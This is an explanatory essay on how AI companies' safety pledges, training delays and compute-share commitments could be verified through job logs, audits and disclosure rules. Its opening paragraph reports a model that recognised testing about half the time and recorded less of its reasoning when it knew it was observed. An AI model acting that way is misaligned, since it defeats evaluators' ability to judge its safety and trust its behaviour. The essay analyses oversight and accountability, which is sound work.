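80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised around half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A gate therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. An unclear result blocks release if the rule is "no release without evidence of safety", but not if the rule is "no release of a model shown to be dangerous".

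Companies have also changed the conditions themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its AI Safety Level 4, a stricter set of safeguards for more dangerous models, by the time it reached Level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found no full definition of Level 4 in its policy. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that the current policy does set capability thresholds for Level 4. The original promise also covered tests to give early warning of those thresholds, but the current policy described none in that detail. The main list of changes didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, so readers had to find this in a marked-up PDF.

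OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar requirements, as 80,000 Hours points out. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

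There is a serious case for such exceptions. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may end up with the most capable model, and a promise that a company will abandon under pressure does little good. But a pledge is supposed to withstand competitive pressure, and if several companies have the same exception, one careless release could weaken the safety conditions at all of them at once.

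A company can still hold back without a pledge, as Anthropic did later in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The statement may be sincere, but "as needed" is not a condition that anyone could test.

A measurable condition might build on the earlier check of testers' catch rate by requiring testers to find at least 18 of the 20 dangerous models. The company could also promise that any change to the conditions applies only to models whose training starts at least three months after the change. It could then correct a badly designed condition, but couldn't relax one for a model that was about to fail.

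### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted more time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve alignment. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

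Anthropic announced that it is delaying its next AI model release and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company has also put off the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one. Smaller research projects are continuing.

Those smaller projects make it hard to tell how much the delay slows capability research. Suppose the postponed run would have taken 40 of every 100 research chip-hours, and safety 6. If Anthropic gives those 40 chip-hours to smaller capability experiments, capability research uses as much compute as it would have without the delay. If it gives them all to safety, safety's share rises from 6 percent to 46 percent. Anthropic announced dates and staff numbers but not how it would divide the freed compute.

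Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A hundred people are about 2 percent of its staff of roughly 5,300, but they would nearly double the 119 safety workers Glass.ai counted, a figure Anthropic considers too low. The move would add about 12 person-years of work if they returned to their old teams after six weeks, or 100 if they stayed for a year.

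Some of that work will be ordinary computer security. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Preventing theft of a dangerous model reduces risk, but it also protects a commercial asset, so a company would pay for much of this work even if it had no interest in safety. A pledge should therefore count security separately from alignment research.

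Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't check Anthropic's training delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The strongest evidence that the date moved is Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October, which told investors about a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Because investors had already been told, the November announcement was less of a new sacrifice than the headlines suggested.

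### Fourteen days between models

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work can start immediately. Amodei wants a law that would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company.

The progress lost during such a wait depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it doubles the speed of research, Anthropic gets as much done in 14 days with the old model as it would in seven with the new one, so it loses about a week of progress. It would lose 30 days in a 60-day wait and 45 in a 90-day wait.

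Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next major models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, 48 days later. If it also finishes training new models about every 48 days, a 60-day wait would always keep its capability researchers at least one model behind. A 14-day wait would keep them behind less than a third of the time.

The exemption for safety work is sensible, since the wait is meant to give researchers time to study the model. But Anthropic decides which projects qualify, and one team might count work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably as alignment while another counts it as product improvement.

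The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access who would verify that a company follows its stated practices. An evaluator who could see which model ran each research job could check the 14-day wait fairly easily.

Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let such evaluators in, but according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither gives them access to everything an employee can see, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also doubts that independent audits and risk reports will change much unless someone can act on a bad result.

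Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and doesn't set an amount of compute for safety. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If a company chose to promise a share of its compute for safety, an external auditor could check whether it kept that promise.

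### Logging, classifying, disclosing and verifying compute

To check a share, the auditor needs records of what the chips did. Dean and Larsen propose a method with these steps:

1. The company logs every job, with the hours and type of chip it used, who ran it and when. For research, the log also points to the code and data. For work that AI agents start, it records which agent started which job.
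2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs into capability work and other work, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods, its likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

The conversion in the second step can greatly change safety's measured share. Suppose a company gives 100 hours on new chips to capability research and 100 hours on old chips to safety. Safety gets half the hours, but if a new chip does as much work as 2.5 old ones, it gets 100 of 350 units of work, or 29 percent. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

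They count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule for its July estimate, which put evenly balanced work in the capability category. The stricter rule leaves less room to relabel capability research as safety, but it also gives a company no credit for useful safety work that also improves capability. If the company has promised to limit capability work, these projects have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same allowance, and the company may drop some of them.

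A related problem arises with laws that apply above a certain development cost or amount of compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that unclear accounting rules let companies game the threshold, and that badly designed ones can discourage companies from reducing risks. For example, if safety tests counted towards the threshold, a company near the limit could escape the law by testing less.

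The published totals might look like the first column below. The second column is Dean and Larsen's example of the same company after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Example disclosure | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
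| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If all the non-capability research at the company in the first column were safety work, safety would get 5.9 percent of the company's research compute. The company would then keep a promise to give safety 5 percent of research compute but break a promise to give it 5 percent of all compute.

After the reallocation, the same category gets 11 of 30 units of research compute, or 37 percent. That would satisfy a one-third minimum if the rule applied to compute. Most of the rise in its share comes from the fall in capability research, since safety's compute less than tripled.

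### How much an audit could miss

Readers need some way to judge whether work labelled as non-capability research is labelled correctly. Dean and Larsen suggest that each company report describe perhaps 30 projects from this category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the category's compute went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, one sample would include a mislabelled project about 45 percent of the time, but six reports over twelve weeks would include one 97 percent of the time. These are only the odds that a mislabelled project is sampled, and a reader would still have to recognise it from its description.

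Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because a company that had to cut capability research would have strong reasons to leave work out of the log or miscategorize it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under that pressure. The estimate is based on argument rather than a trial inside a company.

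If the error is 6 percent of all compute, an audit could confirm that capability work, including the customer use that feeds training, had fallen from 66 percent of compute to roughly 20. A company that reported 20 percent might be using 26, which by Gan's square-root rule would make its research about 14 percent faster than at 20 percent. But the audit couldn't confirm that a company uses 4 percent of its compute for safety, because the possible error is larger than that. A limit on capability research is therefore easier to enforce than a small safety share, particularly if the auditor counts any compute the company can't explain as capability research.

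Dean and Larsen propose such a limit. In the text version of their proposal, they roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. Gan's equation gives a delay of about nine months for a cut from 66 percent to 15 percent, if the period would have lasted 18 months at full speed. The two estimates are reasonably close, given how little anyone knows about how compute affects research. Dean and Larsen think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to agree on something more lasting.

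Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. thezvi is sceptical of using these frameworks, because Anthropic already writes one for the law and keeps its own separate policy. Dean and Larsen want companies to move the figures as soon as possible to documents where misreporting has real legal consequences, such as financial reports. An executive who has to sign the figures would probably want the company's own staff to check them first.

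### A checklist for judging a commitment

1. What is the total, and does it grow? The commitment should name all compute, research compute, staff or money, and say whether it includes idle chips. A percentage of compute secured by a past date shrinks every year as a share of what the company uses.
2. When does it start and end, and how often does the company have to meet it? A quarterly minimum stops a company from leaving everything to the last year. For a delay, the company should register the original date with an outsider before announcing the new one.
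3. What counts as safety? Alignment research, monitoring, security and mixed projects should have separate lines, with a stated rule for the mixed ones.
4. What will the company cut? If it doesn't name the source, a higher safety share may come from customers, from capability research or from chips it was going to buy anyway. Each has a different effect on risk and on rivals.
5. Who checks, and what can they see? An auditor who sees only the final percentages can check little more than the addition. The auditor needs the job log, the right to sample from it, and permission to publish a disagreement.
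6. What follows a breach? The company could have to make up any shortfall before it starts another large training run. It should repay in percentage points rather than chip-hours. If its compute grows fourfold a year, a shortfall of 3 percent of this quarter's compute is only about 2 percent of next quarter's, so repaying in chip-hours would reward it for paying late.
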